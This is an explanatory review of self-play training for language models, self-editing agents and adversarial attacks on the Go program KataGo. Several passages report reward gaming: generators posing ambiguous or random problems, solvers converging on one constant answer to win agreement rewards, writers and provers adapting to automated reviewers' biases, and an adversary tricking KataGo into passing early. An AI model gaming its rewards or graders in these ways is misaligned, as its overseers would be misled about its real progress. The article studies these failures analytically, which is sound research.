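A language model that writes its own mathematics or programming problems needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Since 2025 researchers have tried a Python interpreter, a proof checker and the solver's own majority vote. That choice seems to have strongly affected how long the gains lasted.

### The usual training loop

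Each round of training has four steps:

1. A generator, which most of these papers call a proposer, writes a batch of problems.
2. A solver attempts each problem several times, often 8 to 16.
3. A verifier grades the attempts.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the solver's successful answers more likely and rewards the generator for problems of a suitable difficulty.

The generator and the solver may be separate models, or one model with two different prompts.

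Most of these systems compare each attempt with the average attempt at the same problem. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, none is better than average and the solver learns nothing. Many systems therefore reward the generator with

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the solver's success rate. The reward is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0. It ranks problems in the same order as learnability, p(1 − p), from the previous section.

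A generator can also earn the full reward with a bad problem. "What is 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2)?" has two defensible answers, 16 and 1, depending on whether the division or the multiplication is done first. If the solver gives each answer half the time, p is 0.5 whichever one is in the answer key, and the solver has nothing useful to learn. The generator can earn the same reward by asking for the output of a program that prints the result of a coin toss.

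*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator no reward unless its problem passes a validity check. One part of the check requires the solver's most common answer to match the generator's own. This removes many broken problems, but also valid ones where the solver's most common answer is wrong. The generator also receives "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and checking code for one type of problem. Without them, a generator failed to write valid logic puzzles.

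### A Python interpreter as the verifier

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one language model to write programming problems and solve them. As the generator, the model writes a short program and an input. A Python interpreter then computes the output, so the generator doesn't need to know it. As the solver, the model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits several examples. Some of these problems can be much harder to solve than to write. For example, if the program multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, the solver has to factor 8,633 to find an input that produces it.

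The system accepts a program only if it runs, passes a safety check and is deterministic. A deterministic program gives the same output every time, so this condition excludes the coin toss.

*CompassPlay* (2026) reran this loop with a seven-billion-parameter model and compared it with two variants. The scores are averages over three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, although all the practice problems were about programs.

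| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver, and generator rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver, and generator rewarded by CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the gain came from training the solver. Rewarding the generator for difficulty, as Absolute Zero does, added 1.9 points on coding and nothing on mathematics. The 1.9 points could be partly luck, since the solver-only version ran once.

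CompassPlay's own reward is based on the observation that two equally hard problems can teach different things. For each new problem, it calculates how the solver's parameters would have to change to make a correct solution more likely. It does the same for the solutions to 32 mathematics problems from outside the loop. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. These calculations take extra computing time, and after 69 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), CompassPlay led the difficulty reward by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The loop also uses the 32 outside problems as an anchor, so it is not fully self-contained.

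An interpreter can confirm an answer even when the problem isn't worth solving. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's generator tended to write trivial programs that return their input.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, expect such loops to stall once the model has exhausted what it already knows. Their system can therefore request a solution from a stronger model when every attempt at a problem fails and the problem looks unusually difficult and unfamiliar. With less than 1.2% extra data, a three-billion-parameter model improved its mathematics scores by 53.8% in relative terms. The generator predicts the solver's success rate, and its reward is 1 minus the error in that prediction. This reward doesn't favor hard problems, because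 a generator could earn the full reward by writing trivial problems and predicting that the solver would always succeed.

### The solver's own majority vote

A mathematics problem in plain English doesn't come with a program that computes its answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's own answers to label each question. It starts with two copies of one model, a generator and a solver. The solver answers each question 10 times, and its most common answer becomes the label, in place of a known right answer. Here p is the share of the 10 answers that match the label, so it measures agreement, not accuracy. The question about 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2) could still earn the full reward, minus any penalty for resembling other questions in the batch.

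After training the generator, the researchers have it write 8,000 questions and keep those on which 3 to 7 of the 10 answers agree. The solver then trains to give the majority answer. This can help because a majority is right more often than a single attempt. On a sample of the first round's questions, the untrained model was right 48% of the time, while 79% of the majority answers were right.

But the labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over three rounds. A second estimate, based on Gemini's answers, was lower and covered four rounds. The table shows this second estimate for a four-billion-parameter model, next to the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns are for a version in which one model both generated and solved the problems.

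| Round | Right labels, two models | Score, two models | Right labels, one model | Score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.6% | – | 42.6% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The two-model system made more than four fifths of its gain in the first round and lost much of it in the fourth. Training the generator mattered more here than in the rerun of Absolute Zero. The solver reached only 44.4% when its questions came from an untrained generator.

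Wrong labels probably explain part of the decline, but Huang and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse in round 2, when 53% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model still improved in round 3 with 49%. They suspect that a model training only on its own output also loses variety and reinforces its own biases. Larger models kept improving for more rounds, but every size they tested eventually declined.

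Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* for two mathematics models trained on labels they produced themselves. The models' scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, and further rounds brought little gain or lowered the scores.

### Theorems that a proof checker can verify

Using the proof checker Lean avoids wrong labels. The generator writes a theorem statement and the solver tries to prove it. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the solver never gets credit for one. If no attempt succeeds, the statement may be false or just too hard to prove.

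However, Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. A generator can lengthen a + b = b + a by adding 0 × c to both sides, and can repeat this step indefinitely. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that generators tend to produce artificially complex theorems. They model mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. If the network is well connected, and if training on some theorems helps the solver prove others in the way they assume, a generator that moves between neighbours at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Many of those theorems could be uninteresting, so Chen and Li also propose a way to measure and increase variety.

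*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a third role, a guide, in which the language model scores the quality of each new theorem. The generator also sees theorems that the solver hasn't proved yet, which serve as targets. When the researchers stopped training the generator, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the generator wrote. They also found that the generator can lose its training signal if the solver's attempts become too similar, presumably because near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

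*CompassPlay* applies its reward to this setting too, with 3,323 target theorems and separate seven-billion-parameter models as generator and solver. The generator sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one based on it. The reward compares the parameter changes for the two proofs. At first this reward encouraged copying, because a copy is the surest way to match the original theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for the reward were near copies of their originals, many with only the names changed. Under a plain difficulty reward, the figure was below 1%.

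The researchers then multiplied the reward by the share of the wording that was new, which kept near copies below 0.5%. The solver now needed 93 iterations to prove as many targets (2,010) as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% less computing time. The next 57 iterations added at most 21 more, for a total of 2,031. Each method ran only once. The solver also retried every unproved target in each iteration, so some successes may reflect extra attempts more than greater skill.

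### Better filters or better rewards

When these loops fail, the fault may lie in the reward or in the problems themselves. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two. They used a four-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs and had to predict their output, and they varied three parts of the loop:

- The gate. When it was on, it ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it worked and gave the same output both times. When it was off, it admitted anything in a readable format.
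- The solver's reward. This depended either on the true output or on agreement, meaning the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- The generator's reward. This was 1 − p, with p measured either against the true output or against the output that the generator claimed its program would give.

They ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every expression either fails or returns a single whole number.

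| Gate | Generator's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
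| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every version with the gate learned and every version without it collapsed, so filtering the problems mattered more than the choice of reward. The results in the tiny language are less clear-cut, because each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points. The rise from 53% to around 60% could be partly luck, but the fall to 18% is too large to be explained that way.

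The collapse had two causes. A solver with the agreement reward can earn full marks by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. In Python without the gate, such solvers reached almost perfect agreement within about 200 steps while being wrong nearly every time. Solvers with the true-output reward failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which left no stable answer to learn. In the tiny language, which has no such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting level.

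In the two gated versions with the agreement reward, the solvers never received the true outputs, but the gate still used the Python interpreter to reject programs without a definite answer. These versions therefore don't show that a system can do without an outside grader.

Surprisingly, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed faster when the generator's reward used the true output than when it used the generator's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox, and suggest that the better-informed generator writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts converge sooner. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their main result, because the gate also selects clean programs and yet prevents the collapse. The paradox also depends on how fast the solver collapsed in Python. In the tiny language, the solver with the better-informed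 generator finished at 38%, compared with 18% for the other solver.

Pu and colleagues also tried a leaky gate that admitted some of the programs it should have rejected. These runs used the generator's claimed outputs and the agreement reward. When the gate admitted 5% of the bad programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed (67.4% to 66.8%). Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the gate admitted 20% of them, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even then, an average that included other kinds of tests was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% before training, so it did not show the collapse.

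In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of bad programs. Accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a gate that stayed strict. Oddly, letting through 5% from the start did little harm, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

Even the best version stopped improving. It learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440. Late in training with a strict gate, less than 1% of the generator's problems entered the pool, mainly because the rest were too easy or too hard for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

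### What a model can learn from its own problems

A model can learn something from problems it wrote itself, even though it adds no outside information. Liu and colleagues point out that when one model is generator, solver and verifier, all three roles draw on the same parameters. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, transforming existing data adds no information, so 8,633 contains exactly the same information as its prime factors, 89 and 97. But the theory doesn't account for the computation needed to find those factors, and a solver with limited time can still learn something from practice at factoring.

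Liu and colleagues therefore measure how much a learner of limited size and computing time could get out of some data X. They look for the model P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the average length of the data after compression with the model. For the best P, the first term is the learnable information, and the second is what still looks random to the learner. A million zeros contain almost no learnable information, because a tiny model describes them completely. A million coin tosses also contain almost none, because no model can predict them. A set of problems that share a method contains more, because the model has to describe the method.

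During training with a loop like Absolute Zero's, estimates of this quantity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the generator's problems became more repetitive. In a separate comparison, writing a program from examples offered much more learnable information than predicting a program's inputs or outputs.

They propose keeping the generator and verifier in step with the solver, letting the model's size or thinking time grow, and having the system look for outside material such as documents. Their experiments are small and don't test these remedies. They also concede that learnable information may be useless for the tasks people care about.

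The argument doesn't imply that a loop with an interpreter has to stop early. A program already determines its output, so running it adds no information in Shannon's sense. But the interpreter performs computations that the model would often get wrong, and the solver can learn from the results.

### Starting from the solution

Absolute Zero's problems involve short programs that an interpreter can run. A programming-contest problem asks for a whole new program that works on every allowed input, so its author needs a correct solution to compare answers with. *BenchEvolver* (2026) writes that solution before the problem, as with formulas built around a hidden solution. It takes an existing problem and has a language model change the reference solution so that the old method no longer works. The model then writes a matching problem statement and generates test inputs, and running the new solution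 on those inputs gives the expected outputs.

The statement might still describe a different problem from the one the program solves. BenchEvolver therefore has a model write a second, slow but simple solution and has a model work out the sample answers, both from the statement alone. If these disagree with the reference solution, the system tries to repair the problem and drops it after three failed repairs. It also compares the simple solution with the reference on the hidden tests that are small enough. A panel of models then attempts each problem that passes, and the system keeps the problem only if they do worse on it than on the original.

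With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, 45 of 65 original problems led to at least one accepted new problem. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid. When GPT-5.4-mini instead wrote the statement first, only 29 originals led to an accepted problem, and 79.3% of those problems were valid. Six expert programmers compared original and new problems without knowing which were which. They rated the new ones harder (3.21 out of 5, versus 1.83 for the originals) and slightly clearer.

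The researchers then tested eight models on 55 new problems based on 43 hard originals. The average score fell from 87.0% on the originals to 45.7% on the new problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro often failed the new problems even though it had written them, and its score fell from 96.5% to 56.8%. When writing them, it had started from a working solution and could try up to ten changes per original, with reports on what had failed before, whereas it had only the problem statement when solving them.

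BenchEvolver exaggerates the drop in scores for Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 because it kept only problems on which those two models did badly. GPT-5.5 had no part in the selection, and its score still fell from 97.1% to 62.3%. Even if one in ten problems were faulty and impossible to solve, that would account for at most 10 points of the 41-point average drop.

BenchEvolver also works on scientific programming, but with a weaker check, because a slow, simple solution is often unavailable. A model tries to solve the problem from the statement alone, and BenchEvolver accepts the problem if the best of three attempts passes at least half the tests. This check can reveal a missing assumption in the statement, but it can't reliably detect a scientific error, because the model that checks the problem may make the same error as the model that wrote it.

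To see whether the new problems were useful for training, the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, to both write and solve them. It turned problems it already solved reliably into 586 harder ones.

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% |
| 880 originals | 45.1% | 70.8% |
| 586 new | 47.6% | 71.8% |
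| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% |

Training on the new problems gave slightly better results than training on the originals, even though there were fewer new problems. But the two benchmarks have only 80 and 96 problems, so the advantage of training on both sets over the originals alone amounts to about three problems on one and two on the other. The table also shows each version's best score at any point in training, which favors lucky results. The advantage was larger on a separate set of problems that a different model had written with BenchEvolver, where training on the originals gave 33.7% and training on the new problems gave 38.2%. The experiment covered only one round, so it's unclear whether the improved model could write another useful set.

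### Problems that no program can grade

These experiments show that a model with access to an interpreter or a proof checker can write harder problems, including some it fails itself, and can learn from them. They don't show that the improvement lasts without new outside help. The researchers trained only small models, with at most 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might keep improving for longer, as they did in R-Zero. Even then, higher scores would not imply safety, since self-training can weaken a model's safeguards.

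It is also unclear how to extend these methods to work that no program can grade. Yu and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most studies stay within areas where answers are easy to verify. They also tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which the worse answer had superficial appeal, such as greater length, neater formatting or a more confident tone. Without explicit grading criteria, no model picked the better answer more than 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. With criteria, the averages rose to between 64% and 84%. The researchers chose examples that tend to fool judges, so the models would probably do better on ordinary answers. But training a solver on a judge's verdicts rewards it for finding answers that fool the judge.

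Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that solvers, generators and verifiers can adapt to one another while results on independent tests stall or decline. Such a decline can be hard to detect from the training loop's own measurements. R-Zero's generator is trained to write questions on which about half the solver's answers match the label, and it can keep meeting that target no matter how many labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues found out how much label accuracy had fallen only by comparing the labels with answers from other models.

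## Experiments with software agents that rewrite their own code

The training loops in the previous section change a model's parameters. A software agent can also improve by editing the program around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the code that runs them. Most such agents keep edits that lead to better test scores. An older, stricter proposal required every change to let the system solve a new problem while still solving all the earlier ones.

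### A new task and a new skill together

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a system that searches for a task and a change to itself at the same time. Each candidate is a program that has to do three things within a time limit:

1. It invents a task, including a procedure for checking whether a solver has succeeded.
2. It modifies a copy of the current solver.
3. It shows that the current solver can't do the new task, and that the modified one can do it along with every earlier task.

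The system keeps the first task and solver that pass. It gives more running time to more probable programs, which are usually shorter, and doubles the time limit when they all fail. As a result, it tends to find tasks that are simple to describe and quick to check. A task can also require solving an earlier task faster or with less memory. The generator never needs a separate answer key, because each task comes with a solver that can do it.

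After 100 rounds, PowerPlay has shown that its solver can do 100 particular tasks and that each earlier version failed at least one of them. If the environment is deterministic, like a simulation, it can show this by re-testing. In a changing world it can't recreate the old situations, so it checks that the new solver would respond to the recorded observations with the same actions as before.

The tasks may still be useless. The solver could add a separate piece of code for each trivial task, much like the table of stored counterexamples described earlier. Schmidhuber expects limited memory to eventually force the solver to reuse code, but concedes that practice on invented tasks may slow down learning on some tasks from outside. Because the search always takes the easiest pair it finds, it may also put off hard tasks that would be useful later. The rule doesn't restrict what else the solver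 does, and Schmidhuber advises against running a general version uncontrolled on a network where it could acquire more computers.

Re-testing also takes a lot of computation. Building up a list of 1,000 tasks takes about half a million re-tests, even if the first candidate succeeds every time. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects parts that only 12 of the 1,000 tasks use, 12 re-tests are enough. The system could also freeze its existing parts and only add new ones, or look for a proof that the old tasks still work.

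The amount of re-testing a task requires also influences which tasks the system invents. In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tried the method on a recurrent neural network. The system favored tasks that needed few weight changes and affected few earlier tasks. The network also divided itself into modules that it often reused.

Schmidhuber also proposed looser rules. One allows the solver to forget some skills if the total penalty over all the tasks so far, including those it fails, falls by a set amount. Another allows a change if the chance of forgetting anything is small enough.

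### Test scores in place of proofs

The original Gödel machine needed a proof that a rewrite was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley Gödel Machine, both from 2025, use coding benchmarks instead. Iacob and colleagues say the two systems set the open-source state of the art on agentic coding.

A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement than meeting PowerPlay's rule, because an agent that goes from 60 to 65 correct answers out of 100 may have gained 15 tasks and lost 10 that it used to solve. The higher-scoring agent may also be a poor starting point for further edits. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Huxley Gödel Machine was a response to this second problem. The Huxley Gödel Machine rates an agent by the combined results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks and its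 descendants average 50%, while agent B solves 55% and its descendants average 65%. The system would usually choose B to edit next.

The Huxley machine paper proves that, under certain conditions, perfect knowledge of a clade's value would be enough to implement a Gödel machine within a fixed search budget. The real system has to estimate that value from test results, so it has no such guarantee. It also uses the same test throughout, so the test can saturate.

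### Changing the evaluator without losing track

The Red Queen Gödel Machine extends the Huxley search so that it also improves the evaluator. Each entry in its archive is a workspace with agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade their work, and a meta-agent that edits everything in the workspace, including its own code. The underlying language model stays the same.

The search runs in epochs. The system freezes the current evaluator during each epoch, so all agents in that epoch face the same standard. At the end of each epoch, the system compares the evaluator with challengers that the search has produced, using a fixed set of examples with known labels. The labels are real accept and reject decisions for reviewers of scientific papers and human grades for proof graders. For one of the two coding benchmarks, they record whether a patch (a proposed code change) passed its tests.

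The system gives each evaluator a cautious estimate of accuracy, which it considers 95% likely to be too low. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if its estimate is higher. If the current evaluator is right on 80 of 100 examples, its estimate is about 73%. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 gets only 64%, so the current evaluator stays. It also stays if the estimates are equal.

When the system replaces its evaluator, it erases every score that depended on the old one and re-grades agents when the search returns to them. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. In a separate test on paper reviewing, the system stopped replacing its evaluator as outdated scores built up.

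Replacing the evaluator often would require a lot of computation, so the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Over a run of 12,288 evaluations, the system has to reprocess at most about 25,000 records. If it could replace the evaluator after every evaluation, the limit would be about 75 million.

### How much quality a replacement can lose

Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor. If the system knew Q exactly, a replacement would always raise it. With N equally weighted examples, each replacement would add at least 1/N, so there could be at most N of them. In practice the system has estimates. If each is within η of the true value, then

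Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

Suppose η is 3 percentage points. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 82% might be estimated at 79%, and a challenger with a true accuracy of 77% at 80%. Replacing the evaluator with the challenger would lower true accuracy by 5 points, and no replacement can lower it by more than 6.

The guarantee is weak for small anchors. With 100 examples, the paper's general formula allows the cautious estimate to differ from the average estimate by up to 22 points, which would permit a loss of more than 40 points. Actual losses should be far smaller, and there is no loss if both evaluators have graded the same 100 examples, because the cautious estimate then ranks the evaluators by how many they got right. But small losses can add up over several replacements, and the bound does not cover work unlike the anchor examples.

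### Coding results

The main baseline was a version of the Huxley search with the same kind of meta-agent but a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the Red Queen search added a code reviewer to the usual tests. The table's last row shows the same underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, in a standard agent program. The columns are levels of reasoning effort.

| Coder | Low | Medium | High |
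|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Standard agent | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

The Red Queen coder beat the fixed-evaluator coder by two of the 28 held-out tasks at low and medium effort, and by one at high effort. Each search ran only once, and a second run of either could easily reverse the order.

The reviewer's contribution is also doubtful. The search replaced it three times before producing the winning coder, but Iacob and colleagues found that every reviewer except the last accepted nearly all patches. Each of the earlier replacement reviewers accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests, which gave the search almost no useful information. The final reviewer, introduced after the winning coder, accepted 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones, so it distinguished between them somewhat but rejected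 most of the passing patches.

The search reached its best coder after 587 million tokens and continued to 2.9 billion without selecting a better one. The baseline also reached its best coder early, after 429 million of 2.5 billion tokens. In this run, a more discerning reviewer didn't keep the coder improving.

On Polyglot, an easier benchmark with 166 held-out tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. In their July account, Iacob and colleagues also report that the Red Queen search reached a higher pass rate with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method. On DeepSWE, however, the search used more tokens than the baseline to find its best coder.

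A robot experiment had more repetition, with five searches for each of its two versions. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In one version, the researchers added obstacles to the walking test partway through, and later added wider ones. Agents from those searches wrote better rewards for jumping, a task neither version had used, than agents from the other version. This is better evidence that changing a test can help, but the researchers had planned the harder tests in advance.

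### Papers that win over automated reviewers

In the paper-writing experiment, agents wrote papers from real titles and abstracts, and four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. At about the same search cost, the reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. A longer search raised the Red Queen writer's rate to 40.5%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but the Red Queen writer still led without that reviewer, with 42% accepted against about 26% for the baseline.

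No person read the papers for the experiment, so it is unclear whether they were better science. The four reviewers accepted 2%, 43%, 81% and 29% of the same papers by the Red Queen writer, so at least some of them must be poor judges. In another run, with a different model and a fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the final writer's validation papers, so the search could not improve the acceptance rate any further.

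The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, the Red Queen search saved AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before being replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally strict with both, but similar acceptance rates imply this only if the two sets of papers are equally good. The new reviewer was also less accurate, agreeing with the real decisions on 80% of held-out papers, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

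### Proofs that win over their own grader

The results for proofs were mixed. Three automated graders scored each prover on 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, each worth up to 7 points. The comparison included a hand-built pipeline from researchers who had reported gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad.

| Prover | Mean score | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built pipeline | 4.07 | 55.0% |
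| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best on average across roles | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best at proofs | 4.33 | 48.3% |

The Red Queen prover in the third row only tied with the baseline. The one in the last row had the highest mean, but its search was four times as long as the baseline's, and its lead over the hand-built pipeline is smaller than one standard error (about 0.4). It also earned full marks less often than the pipeline.

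The Red Queen prover's lead over the hand-built pipeline came from the Red Queen grader, which had evolved with the prover. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three graders gave the pipeline full marks on 11. Without the Red Queen grader, the prover's mean score was 4.03 and the pipeline's was 4.08.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that agents may adapt to a judge's biases instead of the real objective. That may have happened here, though the Red Queen grader could also be right about the disputed proofs. Its grades matched human grades more often than the other graders' did, but that comparison used a different set of proofs.

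Iacob and colleagues also switched off parts of the method in smaller proof-writing runs with another model. The full method scored 3.60 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67), and a version with a fixed search evaluator scored 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04). The full method's grader agreed with human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs, and the other version's grader on 65.7%. The full method did better on both measures, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

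### What the anchor can't teach

The anchor limits what the evaluator can learn to recognise. Iacob and colleagues concede that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own boundary between good and bad work, while a weak or biased one lets them drift. Suppose the human reviewers behind the anchor routinely missed a certain statistical error. An evaluator that learned to reject papers with that error would disagree with the reviewers' labels, and could be replaced by one that also missed the error.

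They propose adding other objectives and using the anchor only as a guardrail. The reward for rejecting AI-written papers was a first attempt at this. It taught the reviewer a distinction that the accept and reject decisions didn't contain, but people, not the system, had noticed the bias and chosen the remedy.

### Agents that get only a goal

*Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that have to work out for themselves what counts as improvement. Each agent receives a vague goal, such as becoming a better physicist. It has to find data, choose a training method, write its own tests and decide when to use them. It may update a model's weights or edit the harness, which is the software around the model. The researchers then score the result on hidden questions written by experts. There are 520 of these questions, covering six goals.

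The agents routinely completed the mechanical steps of training and editing, but gains from changing the weights were rare and unstable. The agents' best harness did worse than Qwen-Agent, a harness built by engineers. Agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal and relied on tests that were too narrow, so their measured gains didn't carry over to the hidden questions. Further training and search could also undo earlier improvements. PowerPlay's rule would have prevented this for any skill on its list.

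These failures suggest that choosing what to measure is a separate problem from improving a measured score. The experiment tested the agents available in mid-2026, so stronger ones may do better. But in many of these cases, an agent relying on its own tests could have reported steady progress, and only the hidden questions showed otherwise.

### Rules that the improver can't edit

A designer can instead prevent the system from changing its acceptance rules. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires people to write the acceptance tests for each new capability before anyone builds it. The system can propose changes to its own safety policy, but the proposal format provides no way to refer to the code that evaluates them. Changes that make the policy stricter can take effect automatically if they pass the tests, while changes that loosen it need a person's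 approval.

A separate gate covers changes meant to make the system more capable, and has five rules:

- The change must produce a strict, verified gain and pass a set of attacks.
- The system can't edit the acceptance criteria.
- It must be possible to undo the change in one step.
- The tests can't all be old ones.
- The gain must be in externally checked correctness, not in the model's own confidence.

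Soni checked these rules for all 72 combinations of inputs in a simplified model of the gate. To test the checker, Soni also ran it on five deliberately broken versions of the model, one for each rule, and it caught all five. This is strong evidence that the gate's logic follows the rules. But that logic starts from a gain already counted as "verified", so the check doesn't show that the tests measure anything important. A gate with these rules could still approve every step in the drift example of Moser and colleagues, where the measured score rises while the true score falls.

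Soni also ran the gate with a small language model. The gate accepted a new strategy the system proposed, which raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that made the model less accurate and another that only made it more confident. A gate that compared confidence scores would have accepted the second candidate. This was a single run, and Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests. The method also doesn't produce harder tests. When a model could already solve a type of task, the loop adopted nothing, and people would have had to supply the next test.

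## Evidence from game programs trained by playing themselves

The self-editing agents in the previous section depended on people for labels or hidden questions. A program that learns a board game by playing itself needs neither, because the rules decide who wins. Researchers have studied such programs most closely in Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

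KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo learns by playing against itself and then adjusting the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner.

### How wins become ratings

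To track progress, researchers have new networks play older ones and convert the results into Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a share of their games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of games, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. One KataGo network playing without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against an older network that used 1,600 visits per move, a gap that Wang, Gleave and colleagues put at about 823 points in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

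Ratings also allow comparisons between players who have never met. Wang and colleagues linked games among programs to a few games against professionals, and estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500. The best human player at the time was rated 3,845 and, by the rating formula, should win about 2% of games against KataGo. The estimate assumes that superiority is transitive, with no rock-paper-scissors cycles.

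Go is unusually well suited to self-generated tests. The rules are exact and every finished game has a certain result, so no labels are wrong. The opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the success rate near one half, where learnability is highest. Theory also gives some reason for optimism, because idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit a player who has reached one. Some researchers had argued that superiority in real games becomes more transitive as players get stronger.

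### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary only to beat it. The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo, but it trained only on its own side's moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's parameters. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games.

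The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but the adversary won under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

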